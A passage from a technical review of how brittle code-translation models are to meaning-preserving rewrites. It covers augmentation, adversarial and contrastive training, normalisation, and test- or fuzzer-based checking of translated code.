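loss = 1/(N + M) × [ Σ L(x, y) + Σ L(r(x), y′) ]
```

Here *r(x)* is a rewrite of *x*, and *y′* is its target program. *y′* can be the original reference, so that the model learns to translate both the `for` and `while` versions of `sumRaised` into the same Python text. The reference can also be rewritten to match, so that a Java `while` loop is paired with a Python `while` loop. Either way, the loss rewards one particular text for the rewritten program, although any correct translation would be acceptable.

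CoTR-D, the training half of CoTR, rewrites both sides. For each training pair, Yang and colleagues generate variants of the source and target programs and keep the variants that differ most from the originals. They measure the difference with CodeBERT, which turns each program into a vector. The distance *d* between two programs is the cosine distance between their vectors, which grows with the angle between them:

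```
choose x′ and y′ to maximise  d(x, x′) + d(y, y′)
```

Yang and colleagues keep only the most distant variants because adding all of them would increase the risk of overfitting. Each distance involves only one side of the pair, so the formula as written selects the two variants independently. A Java function with a new loop could be paired with a Python function that only has its branches swapped. The pair is still a valid translation, and training on it may help keep the model from learning that a `while` loop always corresponds to a `while` loop.

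Choosing variants by distance probably also favours those that combine several rules, which are the most likely to be faulty. Nobody ran test cases on the rewritten training pairs.

### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each source program with the loss at the worst nearby input. Yang and colleagues apply it to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the source tokens when they enter the model. With *E(x)* for these vectors and δ for a small change to them, the objective is:

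```
minimise over the parameters:
    average over (x, y) of  [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(E(x) + δ, y) ]
```

The inner part finds the change, no longer than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that point. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so projected gradient descent approximates it by repeating three steps:

1. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the embeddings, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest.
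2. Move δ by a fixed step α in that direction, so that δ becomes δ + α *g*/‖*g*‖.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to length ε.

Suppose a token's vector has only two numbers, α is 0.3 and ε is 0.5. Starting from zero, a gradient of (3, 4) gives δ = (0.18, 0.24). If the next gradient is (0, 2), δ moves to (0.18, 0.54). Its length is now 0.57, which exceeds ε, so the third step shortens it to (0.16, 0.47). Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

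Because the reference translation stays the same, this objective trains the model to keep its output unchanged when the vectors move slightly. It does not directly train the model to handle rewritten programs. A moved vector usually doesn't correspond to any token, and changing a `for` loop into a `while` loop alters the number of tokens, which a small δ cannot do. The method could still help indirectly, because it penalises near-ties between a correct and a wrong token, whose order a tiny movement can reverse. The resulting wider margins should make the model less likely to fail after a rewrite.

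Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, searched over real programs instead. Their inner maximum runs over a set *Q* of rewrites:

```
minimise over the parameters:
    average over (x, y) of  [ max over q in Q of  L(q(x), y) ]
```

Gradient steps cannot turn one program into another, so one study generated all the variants of each program before training, then trained on the variant with the highest loss. It used seven rewrites, including renaming variables and inserting print statements, and trained networks to predict a Java or Python function's name from its body. Predictions were scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the words in the predicted and true names.

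On one Java dataset, an ordinary network's F1 was 40.8 on unchanged functions and 14.6 when an attacker could choose the worst of eight variants, one of which combined five rewrites. Training on the seven single rewrites lowered its F1 on unchanged functions to 37.9 but raised its F1 under attack to 33.8. Adding the combined variant to the training raised F1 under attack only to 34.8, so training on single rewrites also protected against a combination of them. However, the attack used only kinds of rewrite that were included in the training.

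The same objective would be computationally feasible for CoTR's rules. A program has at most 15 rewrites, so finding the worst case takes at most 16 loss computations per pair. Like a correct function name, a reference translation stays correct after most rewrites, so the target would not have to change.

### CoTR-D's results

Yang and colleagues tested augmentation and adversarial training on embeddings separately and together, as CoTR-D. Each cell below gives Pass@1 followed by the robust pass, both in percent, and the averages cover the ten fine-tuned models.

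| Model and direction | Ordinary | Augmentation | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, Java to Python | 76.0 / 60.0 | 69.5 / 69.0 | 77.5 / 66.5 | 74.5 / 74.0 |
| CodeT5, Python to Java | 70.0 / 60.0 | 61.5 / 58.0 | 72.5 / 67.0 | 71.0 / 66.5 |
| PLBART, Java to Python | 70.0 / 47.0 | 51.5 / 50.0 | 69.5 / 56.0 | 68.0 / 65.5 |
| PLBART, Python to Java | 22.5 / 17.0 | 44.0 / 41.5 | 16.5 / 15.5 | 56.5 / 55.0 |
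| Average, Java to Python | 58.9 / 41.7 | 58.0 / 55.3 | 61.7 / 51.7 | 62.4 / 59.1 |
| Average, Python to Java | 47.5 / 35.2 | 50.9 / 47.3 | 47.8 / 43.2 | 54.8 / 50.9 |

Augmentation nearly removed CodeT5's brittleness under these rules when it translated from Java to Python. The retrained model translated 139 programs correctly and failed on only one of them after the rules were applied. But the original model had translated 152 correctly, so part of the improvement in robust drop came with a loss of accuracy. The tradeoff was worse from Python to Java. Robust drop fell from 14.3% to 5.7%, but robust pass also fell, from 60% to 58%, so the retrained model translated fewer programs reliably than the original.

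Across all ten models, augmentation raised the robust pass in 19 of 20 cases and lowered Pass@1 in seven. CodeT5's loss of 13 programs from Java to Python could be partly chance, but PLBART's loss of 37 can't be. Yang and colleagues suggest that some models put too much weight on the added data. As evidence, they plot the original and rewritten programs in two dimensions, using CodeBERT's vectors, and find that the two sets largely overlap. That overlap makes an 18.5-point fall harder to explain. The fall could also come from faulty rewrites or from the rewritten references, which give the model many more Python `while` loops to imitate, each with a counter that it could get wrong.

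The combination did better than either method alone. It raised the robust pass in all 20 cases and lowered Pass@1 in only two, by three programs in one and four in the other. The journal version has similar results for larger models. Yang and colleagues report that CodeLlama's Pass@1 on Java-to-Python translation rose from 80.5% to 85.5% and its robust pass from 71% to 84.5%.

### Would the gain carry over?

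These are large improvements, and Yang and colleagues write that CoTR-D protects models against "various types of attacks". But their scores after retraining cover only CoTR's own rewrites. The training and test variants come from the same four rules, so a model could do well by learning to handle four specific changes. A simple check would have been to rerun RADAR and ALERT, which rename identifiers and were already part of the study, on the retrained models. Another would be to train on three rules and test on the fourth.

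The results for adversarial training alone are more encouraging on this point. It cut the average robust drop from 29% to 16% for Java to Python, and from 26% to 10% for Python to Java. Because the method uses no rewritten programs, at least that part of the gain can't come from practice with the test rules.

Augmentation also enlarges a very small training set. One variant for each of the 2,600 pairs would double it, and some of the benefit may come from having more examples or more training steps. Xie and colleagues' extra references raised CodeT5's accuracy by 7 to 10 points without any rewriting of the source programs. PLBART also seems to have had too little data for translating Python to Java. Augmentation raised its number of correct translations of unchanged programs from 45 to 88, which would be hard to explain if augmentation mainly taught the model to resist rewrites. Adversarial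 training alone lowered the number to 33, but combining it with augmentation raised the number to 113.

The missing control is a model trained on the same amount of plain data, either 2,600 more ordinary pairs or the same pairs twice. Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, included such a control when they pre-trained decoder-only models. They built 55 million pairs of ordinary and obfuscated code in seven languages, replacing names with placeholders such as `VAR_3`, and trained models to translate in both directions. Their baseline models also trained on 272 billion tokens, with ordinary code in place of the obfuscated code and the pairs.

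Training on obfuscated pairs raised the share of problems that the largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters, solved on ReCode's syntax-changed prompts from 26.2% to 36.0%, a relative gain of 37%. The same models also improved on ordinary completion problems in five languages, from 16.7% to 23.6%, a relative gain of 41%. The training therefore improved code completion in general, with little sign that it reduced sensitivity to form in particular.

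Paul and colleagues also gave finished baseline models extra training on 8 billion tokens of the pairs. This barely changed the largest model's score on the syntax-changed prompts, which was 26.9% afterward. If brief training on rewritten code does so little for general robustness, CoTR-D's large effect from a few thousand pairs may well be specific to its four rules. But the two studies differ in task and model, so this is only a suspicion.

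### Retraining on damaged programs

Chen and colleagues also use the term adversarial training, but their method has no inner maximum. It adds the loss on altered source programs to the loss on the originals and leaves the reference unchanged, so it is augmentation with *y′* = *y*. The table shows BLEU for translation between Java and C# on altered programs, before and after this retraining. The first column gives the ordinary model's score on unaltered programs.

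| Model | Unaltered | New signature | Deleted subtree | Depth-first order | Breadth-first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 82.0 | 78.1 → 82.1 | 47.7 → 66.1 | 8.7 → 46.9 | 11.9 → 34.9 |
| PLBART | 80.7 | 60.1 → 81.2 | 10.5 → 55.3 | 3.4 → 27.7 | 1.8 → 26.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 76.6 | 73.5 → 78.1 | 42.5 → 56.5 | 9.3 → 35.3 | 15.8 → 24.8 |
| UniXcoder | 76.6 | 72.3 → 76.6 | 37.6 → 59.3 | 25.5 → 46.2 | 23.8 → 37.2 |

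All the scores rose, and the models stopped returning empty strings for scrambled input. When the signature was changed by renaming the function, all four models were back at or above their scores on unaltered programs.

The gains on damaged programs are of doubtful value. When part of the source program is missing but the reference is complete, the loss rewards the model for inventing the missing part. Given `if () s += a[i]; else s += t;`, the model learns to supply a plausible condition. That raises its BLEU, but an organisation translating a working system needs a model that reproduces the conditions in the source program, and training it to guess could make it do so less reliably.

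Chen and colleagues tested transfer only between the two token orders. They trained models on programs in breadth-first order and tested them on programs in depth-first order, and vice versa. CodeT5 scored 67.6 on depth-first programs after training on breadth-first ones, but only 46.9 after training on depth-first ones. All four comparisons show the same pattern. Training on a different order should not beat training on the order used in the test, so the two sets of scores probably come from different set-ups, such as one translation direction against an average of two. Even if the transfer is real, both orders contain the same tokens as the original program, so the result doesn't show whether transfer extends to renaming or loop changes.

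### Changing the pre-training

Contrastive pre-training works on the encoder's vectors instead of its output. Let *h* be the vector for a program and *h⁺* the vector for an equivalent variant. A standard version of the loss is:

```
loss = − log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ)/τ) ]
```

The sum covers *h⁺* and the vectors of other programs, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.1 and two other programs at similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, a variant at 0.9 gives a loss of 0.02 and a variant at 0.6 gives 0.35. Training therefore moves the vectors of equivalent programs closer together and those of other programs further away.

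The loss does not include a target program, so it does not constrain how the model translates a rewritten program. It also tends to compare a program with unrelated ones, which a model can tell apart by their names. The loss therefore does not force the encoder to distinguish `a[i] > t` from `a[i] < t`, a difference that a translation has to preserve.

ContraBERT, whose pre-training includes a contrastive loss, had mixed results in the CoTR tests. It lost a smaller share of its correct translations than GraphCodeBERT in three of four tests with renamed identifiers. For example, when ALERT renamed identifiers in Java-to-Python translation, ContraBERT lost 20% and GraphCodeBERT lost 36%. Under CoTR's rules, ContraBERT did better than GraphCodeBERT in one translation direction and worse in the other. Both models start fine-tuning with an untrained decoder, which may hide what the encoder has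 learned.

NatGen is pre-trained to recover a function *c* that a developer wrote from an artificially rewritten version φ(*c*), using the loss L(φ(*c*), *c*). Every rewrite of a function therefore has the same target output, but that output is in the same language as the input, so pre-training includes no translation. Fine-tuning then uses ordinary source-target pairs.

*NatGen* describes six kinds of rewrite. Four also appear in the tests: exchanging loops, swapping branches, swapping the sides of a comparison, and renaming variables. The other two insert dead code and replace plain code with confusing equivalents, such as `i = j++` for two separate statements. The model started from CodeT5's parameters and trained for about a week on two consumer graphics cards. Before this training, CodeT5 restored none of the original functions exactly. Afterwards, the model restored 99% of functions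 with dead code but only about 40% of those with renamed variables, because the developer's names are often impossible to guess.

Some of the rewrites change what the program does. The loop rule copies the update step before every `continue`, which avoids the endless loop described earlier, but also before every `break`. If a function searches an array, breaks at a match and returns `i`, the rewritten version returns a position one too high. In the paper's example of confusing code, `high = mid + 1` becomes `high = mid++`, which assigns `mid` instead of `mid + 1`. In such cases the model learns to write a program that behaves differently from its input.

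NatGen was barely ahead of CodeT5 on translation between Java and C#, with 66.2% against 65.9% exact matches in one direction and 67.3% against 66.0% in the other. It was also no more robust than CodeT5 to CoTR's rewrites, although its training had covered three of the four kinds. Learning to undo rewrites within one language evidently does not automatically carry over to translation.

### Training on what the program does

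The remedies so far compare the model's output with a fixed text or vector. When a model is trained on execution results, its translation only has to behave correctly.

Ke and colleagues translate between C and CUDA with two models that train each other on filtered data. The Translator writes a version of each function in the other language, and the Tester writes unit tests for the original. The system runs both programs on the tests and keeps the pair only if all their outputs match, because a mismatch could come from an error in either the translation or the test. The Translator then trains on the remaining pairs by back-translation, using the ordinary negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. The Tester also trains on these pairs, and the cycle repeats.

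The starting data was 14,687 C functions and 28,756 CUDA functions, none of them paired. On C-to-CUDA translation, Pass@1 rose from 56.2% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) and from 56.1% to 85.6% for Llama 3 (8 billion).

Filtering programs by their test results in this way is close to reinforcement learning. If a generated program earns a reward of 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, the basic update for a passing program is the same as the NLL gradient, and a failing program has no effect. The main difference is that Ke and colleagues train in the reverse direction, so the target is always human-written code. They measured accuracy on programs in their original form and trained on one machine-written version of each function, so the effect on brittleness is unknown.

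A reward could target brittleness directly by covering several versions of each program:

```
reward(x) = share of x, r₁(x), …, r_m(x) whose translation passes the tests for x
```

An objective based on running tests matches the definition of robustness more closely than any other objective here, since a translation can use a `for` loop, a `while` loop or a one-line expression as long as it works. The same tests work for every version of a source program, and running the original can supply the expected outputs. With CoTR's rules, one pass over 2,600 training programs would need up to 41,600 translations and, at five tests each, 208,000 test runs. Someone would first have to write or generate the tests, because CoTR's training pairs have none.

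The reward has to compare translations with the source program and not just with each other, because a translator that returned an empty function for every input would be perfectly consistent. An alternative that takes less compute avoids execution by adding a penalty to the NLL for any difference between P(*y* | *x*) and P(*y* | *r(x)*). The NLL term keeps the model tied to the reference. But the penalty requires the same text for both versions of the program, so it would also penalize a model for translating a `while` loop faithfully as a `while` loop.

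### Changing the input instead of the model

A normaliser rewrites every source program into one standard form before the model receives it. For CoTR's rules, it could turn all loops into `while` loops, write out shorthand assignments, flip `>` into `<`, and swap branches wherever a condition uses `<=`. Every version of `sumRaised` that the four rules produce would then become the same text:

```java
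static int sumRaised(int[] a, int t) {
    int s = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < a.length) {
        if (t < a[i]) s = s + a[i]; else s = s + t;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return s;
}
```

If the model always returns the same output for the same input, its robust drop under these rules is zero by construction, which no retraining can guarantee. However, a model fine-tuned on ordinary code may translate normalised code badly. The obvious solution is to normalise the source programs in the training pairs as well and leave the references unchanged. The loss becomes L(norm(*x*), *y*), and the model still learns to write natural Python.

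The guarantee covers only the differences that the normaliser removes, which don't include dead code or renamed variables. Replacing all names with placeholders would remove differences in naming, but it would also discard clues that a translator from Python to Java needs to choose types. Compiler IR standardises code much further, and TransCoder-IR's low accuracy when translating from IR alone suggests how much a model loses when code no longer resembles what people write. Mistakes in a normaliser also matter more than mistakes in a test, because they put bugs into the translated system instead of distorting a score. The normaliser therefore has to skip any loop, assignment or comparison that it can't rewrite safely, and programs that contain them stay exposed to brittleness. Using a language model to normalise code carries the same risk, as most of the large models that restored obfuscated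 code before translating it did worse.

Malyala, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On ML-Based Program Translation*, edited programs both before and after TransCoder translated them. They examined 50 translations in each direction between Java and Python, looked for recurring errors, and wrote a rule for each:

- TransCoder failed on all six Java functions with complicated `for` loops, such as one that moves two counters towards each other. Turning these into `while` loops improved every translation.
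- It failed on all 19 Java functions with an array parameter. Changing the parameter to a list fixed them.
- In half of the translations into Java, it added conditions that the Python program didn't have. A rule applied afterwards deletes any such condition.

Malyala and colleagues report that every rule succeeded whenever it applied, and that the rules improved TransCoder by 86% from Java to Python and by 50% in the other direction. They defined success loosely. A rule succeeded if it made a translation compile that hadn't before, or if it made one that compiled but was wrong behave more like the original in a reader's judgement. Before any edits, they counted only 22% of the Java-to-Python translations and 18% of the Python-to-Java translations as mostly correct, far below TransCoder's published accuracy of 56% to 69%. This is partly because they first gave the model whole files, including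 a main method and test code, when it was built for single functions.

The rule that deletes conditions is also risky, because a Java translation may need a check that the Python program doesn't. For example, a negative index is legal in Python but throws an exception in Java.

Rewriting complicated `for` loops as `while` loops preserves a program's meaning and improved TransCoder's translations, whereas CodeT5 failed on some programs after a loop exchange. No single standard form is likely to suit every model, so anyone building a normaliser has to choose the form by testing it on the translator that will receive the code.

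## What brittleness means for the reliability of translated code

Some translation failures are much easier to catch than others. In one of the two CodeT5 failures that Yang and colleagues published, the translation after the loop exchange contained syntax errors, which Python reports before it runs any of the file. In the other, the translation after the condition exchange ran but behaved incorrectly. In the running example, a similar mistake would turn `t < a[i]` into `a[i] < t`, and the function would return a wrong sum without an error message.

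### Failures that run

Yang and colleagues recorded how many translations of unmodified programs had no errors that prevent execution and how many passed the tests. The table gives their percentages as counts out of 200 programs.

| Model | Direction | Could not run | Ran but failed a test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Java to Python | 5 | 43 | 152 |
| PLBART | Java to Python | 22 | 38 | 140 |
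| CodeBERT | Java to Python | 68 | 51 | 81 |
| CodeT5 | Python to Java | 32 | 28 | 140 |
| PLBART | Python to Java | 126 | 29 | 45 |
| CodeBERT | Python to Java | 110 | 31 | 59 |

Of CodeT5's 48 failed Python translations, 43 ran, so a developer who accepted every Python translation that ran would have been wrong 22% of the time (43 of 195). In Java, the compiler rejected more than half of CodeT5's failed translations.

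Better models improved mostly by producing fewer translations that could not run. From Python to Java, the number of these ranged from 31 to 126 across the ten fine-tuned models, while the number that ran and gave wrong answers stayed between 18 and 35. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) found a similar pattern in large language models. Compile errors ranged from 14% to about 75% of translations, but run-time errors only from 11% to 20% and wrong results from 9% to 15%. Almost all the Java from Codestral, the best model in that comparison, compiled, yet 12.5% of it failed the tests. In the same study, using several prompts in a row reduced compile errors but increased mismatches in behaviour, so fixing a translation until it compiles can replace an error the compiler would catch with one it cannot.

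The target language also affects when errors appear. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) reports almost no compile-stage errors for Python, whose failures appear when the code runs. A misspelt variable in a Python branch that rarely executes can stay hidden for months, whereas a Java compiler would reject it. Some compile errors are trivial, however. Large models sometimes wrap a correct program in formatting marks or add a sentence of explanation, and the compiler rejects the output.

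When recent models translate short functions, few of the translations that compile are wrong. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, tested 11 methods on two sets of functions. On the first set, 94.1% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's translations compiled and 92.9% passed the tests, so about 1.3% of those that compiled were wrong. On the second set, 5% were wrong. For CodeT5+, a successor of CodeT5, the rates were 19% and 11%. If DeepSeek's rates carried over to a system of 500 functions, however, between 6 and 25 functions would compile but give wrong answers. For whole classes, Fan and colleagues found that compiling was much easier than passing the tests.

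### The same split after a rewrite

Yang and colleagues did not report how many of the translations that failed because of their rewrites could still run. CodeT5 lost 32 correct Python translations under the CoTR rules. If none of the faulty translations ran, 26% of the running translations would be wrong, and if all of them ran, 38% would be.

Ludwig and colleagues report how many translations of rewritten programs compiled and how many were correct, in tests that translated CUDA into OpenMP, another way of writing parallel code. They translated many rewritten variants of the computational core of each of 16 scientific applications. For a routine called winograd, 219 of 234 translations by a fine-tuned CodeLlama compiled, but none of the 252 that they checked for correctness matched the original on all inputs. One fault was that the translation computed the row and the column of each position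 with the same formula, so it filled in only the diagonal of the output. For a routine called cross, all 67 translations compiled and all 61 that they checked were correct. Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a translation is correct.

Their table has no results for the unmodified programs, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the rewrites. A model that mistranslates winograd in every form is inaccurate but not brittle. Eniser and colleagues compared each program with its rewrite and separated changes in compilation from changes in return values, but they counted translations that a rewrite fixed together with those it broke. No study seems to report, for the same programs before and after rewriting, how many translations failed to compile and how many ran with wrong results.

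Wrong answers are often easy to find once somebody runs the code. *Enhancing LLMs in Long Code Translation through Instrumentation and Program State Alignment* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-Coder-V2's translations crash or give wrong answers, they usually do so on every test. The reversed comparison above would also fail on almost any array. But some faults depend on the size of the input. In one of Ludwig and colleagues' examples, a loop stopped after 128 columns because the translator had used a hardware setting as the loop limit, so the error appeared only on wider data. Finding such faults took five half-hour campaigns of testing on generated inputs for each variant.

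### A pass rate for somebody else's code

A benchmark's pass rate is an average over the styles of the programs in it. An organisation's own rate depends on its own mix:

```
pass rate on your code = Σ over styles s of (share of your code in s) × (pass rate in s)
```

Suppose a model correctly translates 80% of functions with `for` loops and 50% of those with `while` loops. On a benchmark where nine functions in ten use `for` and the rest use `while`, it scores 77%. If an organisation's code uses `while` in 60% of its functions and `for` in the rest, the model would translate only 62% of them correctly. The organisation would need the pass rate for each style to calculate this, and benchmark results rarely include it.

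On the robust pass measure, CodeT5 translated 60% of the Java programs correctly in every version that CoTR tried. An organisation could expect at least about that rate on similar programs in any mix of those versions, subject to sampling error. There is no corresponding upper limit, because CoTR never checked whether rewriting the 48 programs that CodeT5 got wrong would have led to correct translations.

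A manager budgeting for repairs needs the model's average score on the organisation's own mix of coding styles, while someone who can't test the translated code needs the worst-case score. Neither score identifies the faulty functions. The two scores may be close for strong models, since their averages barely changed on obfuscated code, but nobody has measured the difference for the newest models.

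An organisation's code can differ from a benchmark in more than style. Weiss and colleagues had 12% more success translating C into Rust on public files than on internal files from the car industry, although the internal files were slightly shorter on average. A trial on the organisation's own code is therefore more informative than any published score. If 40 of 50 randomly chosen functions translate correctly in such a trial, the true success rate probably lies between 69% and 91%.

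### A translator that checks its own output

Weiss and colleagues show how far automatic checks can make up for an unreliable model. They used 50 C files containing 76 functions. Thirty were internal automotive code, which the models should not have seen in training. Ten came from open-source libraries and ten from programming contests. The files averaged 40 lines, and the longest had 296.

Their system works as follows:

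1. A language model translates the C file into Rust, with an instruction to keep all names unchanged.
2. The Rust compiler and a style checker examine the result. If they find errors, the system sends the messages back to the model and asks for a corrected version.
3. If the code passes, a fuzzer generates inputs for a fixed time, runs the C and the Rust functions on them, and compares the outputs.
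4. If any output differs, the system sends the model that counterexample and asks again, up to five attempts in total.

Weiss and colleagues ran the whole process 20 times per file. Their score, pass@5, is the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, averaged over the files. With GPT-4o mini they obtained:

| Attempts allowed in each run | Rust code compiles | Also passes the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
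| 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

One round of feedback gave nearly all the benefit. Weiss and colleagues suggest that after that, it is often better to use the computation for a fresh run. Feedback eventually got every file to compile, but about a fifth of the files still didn't pass the fuzzer. The gap between the share of files that compiled and the share that passed the fuzzer was 19 points with one attempt and 21 with five, so feedback removed compile errors without narrowing the gap. A few of the remaining failures came from the test setup. For example, the model sometimes turned a C macro into a Rust function, and the fuzzer then found no matching function in the C code.

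Feedback also narrowed the differences between models. Without it, GPT-4o mini was about 50% more likely to succeed in a single run than Phi-4, a small open model. With feedback, the gap shrank to 13%, and Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o mini when each model had between four and eleven runs. The reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini did better on the first attempt and still gained about 20% from the first round of feedback.

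The 51 rewrites covered comments, names, declarations, functions, loops and conditions. Most of them, including swapping `for` and `while` loops, left GPT-4o mini's score close to its score on unchanged files. The exception was a rewrite in which a language model moved blocks of code into new functions. Weiss and colleagues think this complicates the control flow and leaves more room for error. The rewriting model may also have made mistakes when it moved the code, which could be another reason for the lower score.

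This result is much milder than CodeT5's, but the two aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o mini had five runs with feedback for each rewrite, while CodeT5 had one attempt and lost credit if any of up to 15 rewrites broke its translation. Without feedback, the average over random sets of rewrites fell by only 0.01, which suggests that the model itself was fairly steady on these files.

### What a clean check is worth

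Fuzzing does not prove that two programs are equivalent. Weiss and colleagues call a clean result a strong indication of equivalence because their functions are small. A fuzzer that draws values at random will probably miss a fault that appears for only one of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer.

When a system retries until the fuzzer finds no fault, the translations it accepts are more likely to be faulty for difficult programs. Suppose that on each attempt a model writes a correct translation with probability *r* and a faulty one that the fuzzer misses with probability 1%. The share of accepted translations that are faulty is then 0.01/(*r* + 0.01), which is about 1% for an easy program with *r* = 0.9 and about 17% for a hard one with *r* = 0.05. Reviewers should therefore look first at translations that needed many attempts.

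Two checking tools can also agree on a wrong verdict. *MatchFixAgent* (2025) describes an AI system that judges whether a translation is equivalent to the original code. A hand check of 110 verdicts on which this system and an earlier tool agreed found that four were wrong. In one case, a Go function returned zero for a word missing from its table, while the Rust translation returned an error. Both tools accepted the translation because neither had tested that case thoroughly.

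### Rewrites as extra attempts

A model that fails on one version of a program may succeed on another. Weiss and colleagues used this to gain up to 9% by keeping the best result among 20 versions of each file.

The comparison was uneven, because the best of 20 versions, with five runs each, draws on up to 100 runs per file, while the baseline allows five. More attempts help even if rewriting has no effect. A file that the system translates correctly in 5% of runs has a 23% chance of at least one success in 5 runs, 64% in 20 and over 99% in 100. In the same study, GPT-3.5 translated 44 of the 50 files (88%) in at least one of 20 plain runs, which is about what GPT-4o mini would reach if the 9% gain were added to its 0.79. *BabelCoder* (2025), a translation system in which several AI agents cooperate, also solved more problems over five plain runs (93.3%) than in any single run.

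A fair test would compare 20 runs on the unchanged file with one run on each of 20 rewritten versions. Rewriting should work better when a model fails on a particular form almost every time, since running it again on the same input then achieves little. It is also the natural way to get a second attempt from a model that always gives the same output for the same input, as CodeT5 does with beam search. For a model that samples its output, repeating the same input is simpler and may work just as well.

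### Disagreement as a warning

All of these methods need a way to recognise a correct translation. If the original program still runs, the best check is to compare its outputs with the translation's. If it no longer runs because the hardware or compiler is gone, and nobody wrote tests, a developer could translate both the source program and a meaning-preserving rewrite of it, then run the two translations on generated inputs. If their outputs differ on a valid input, at least one translation is wrong. Even if the outputs match, both translations may contain the same mistake.

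How useful the warning is depends on how often it appears for wrong translations. In CoTR's data, 32 of CodeT5's 152 correct Python translations would trigger a false alarm, because at least one rewrite led to a translation with different results. Nobody knows how many of the 48 wrong translations would trigger a warning, so the table shows four possibilities.

| Wrong translations flagged, of 48 | Share of flagged translations that are wrong | Share of unflagged translations that are wrong |
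|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27% | 23% |
| 24 | 43% | 17% |
| 36 | 53% | 9% |
| 48 | 60% | 0% |

Of the 200 translations, 48 (24%) are wrong. If the method flags only 12 of these, reviewing the flagged functions is hardly better than reviewing functions picked at random. If it flags 36, a reviewer who checks all 68 flagged functions finds three quarters of the errors.

There is no published evidence on which row is realistic for code translation. Eniser and colleagues counted thousands of disagreements but did not report how many of the translations involved were wrong. Wu and colleagues' survey lists systems that choose between candidate translations by agreement, for example by comparing the order of the programs' system calls, but gives no figures for how well agreement predicts correctness.

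Studies of related tasks suggest that inconsistent outputs can reveal errors, but consistent outputs from one model can still be wrong. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) compared how translation services rendered the same phrase in different sentences, and the inconsistencies exposed 123 wrong translations in Google Translate and 142 in Bing. These counts don't show how many errors the method missed. In code generation, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, found that a single model often produces the same wrong program across samples, and that agreement across several models tracked correctness more closely. A developer who treats disagreement between translations as a warning would probably do better to translate the rewritten program with a second model, so that the two translations are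 less likely to share a mistake.

The missing figure would be easy to obtain. Translating the rewrites of CodeT5's 48 failures and comparing the outputs with the original translations would show which row of the table applies.
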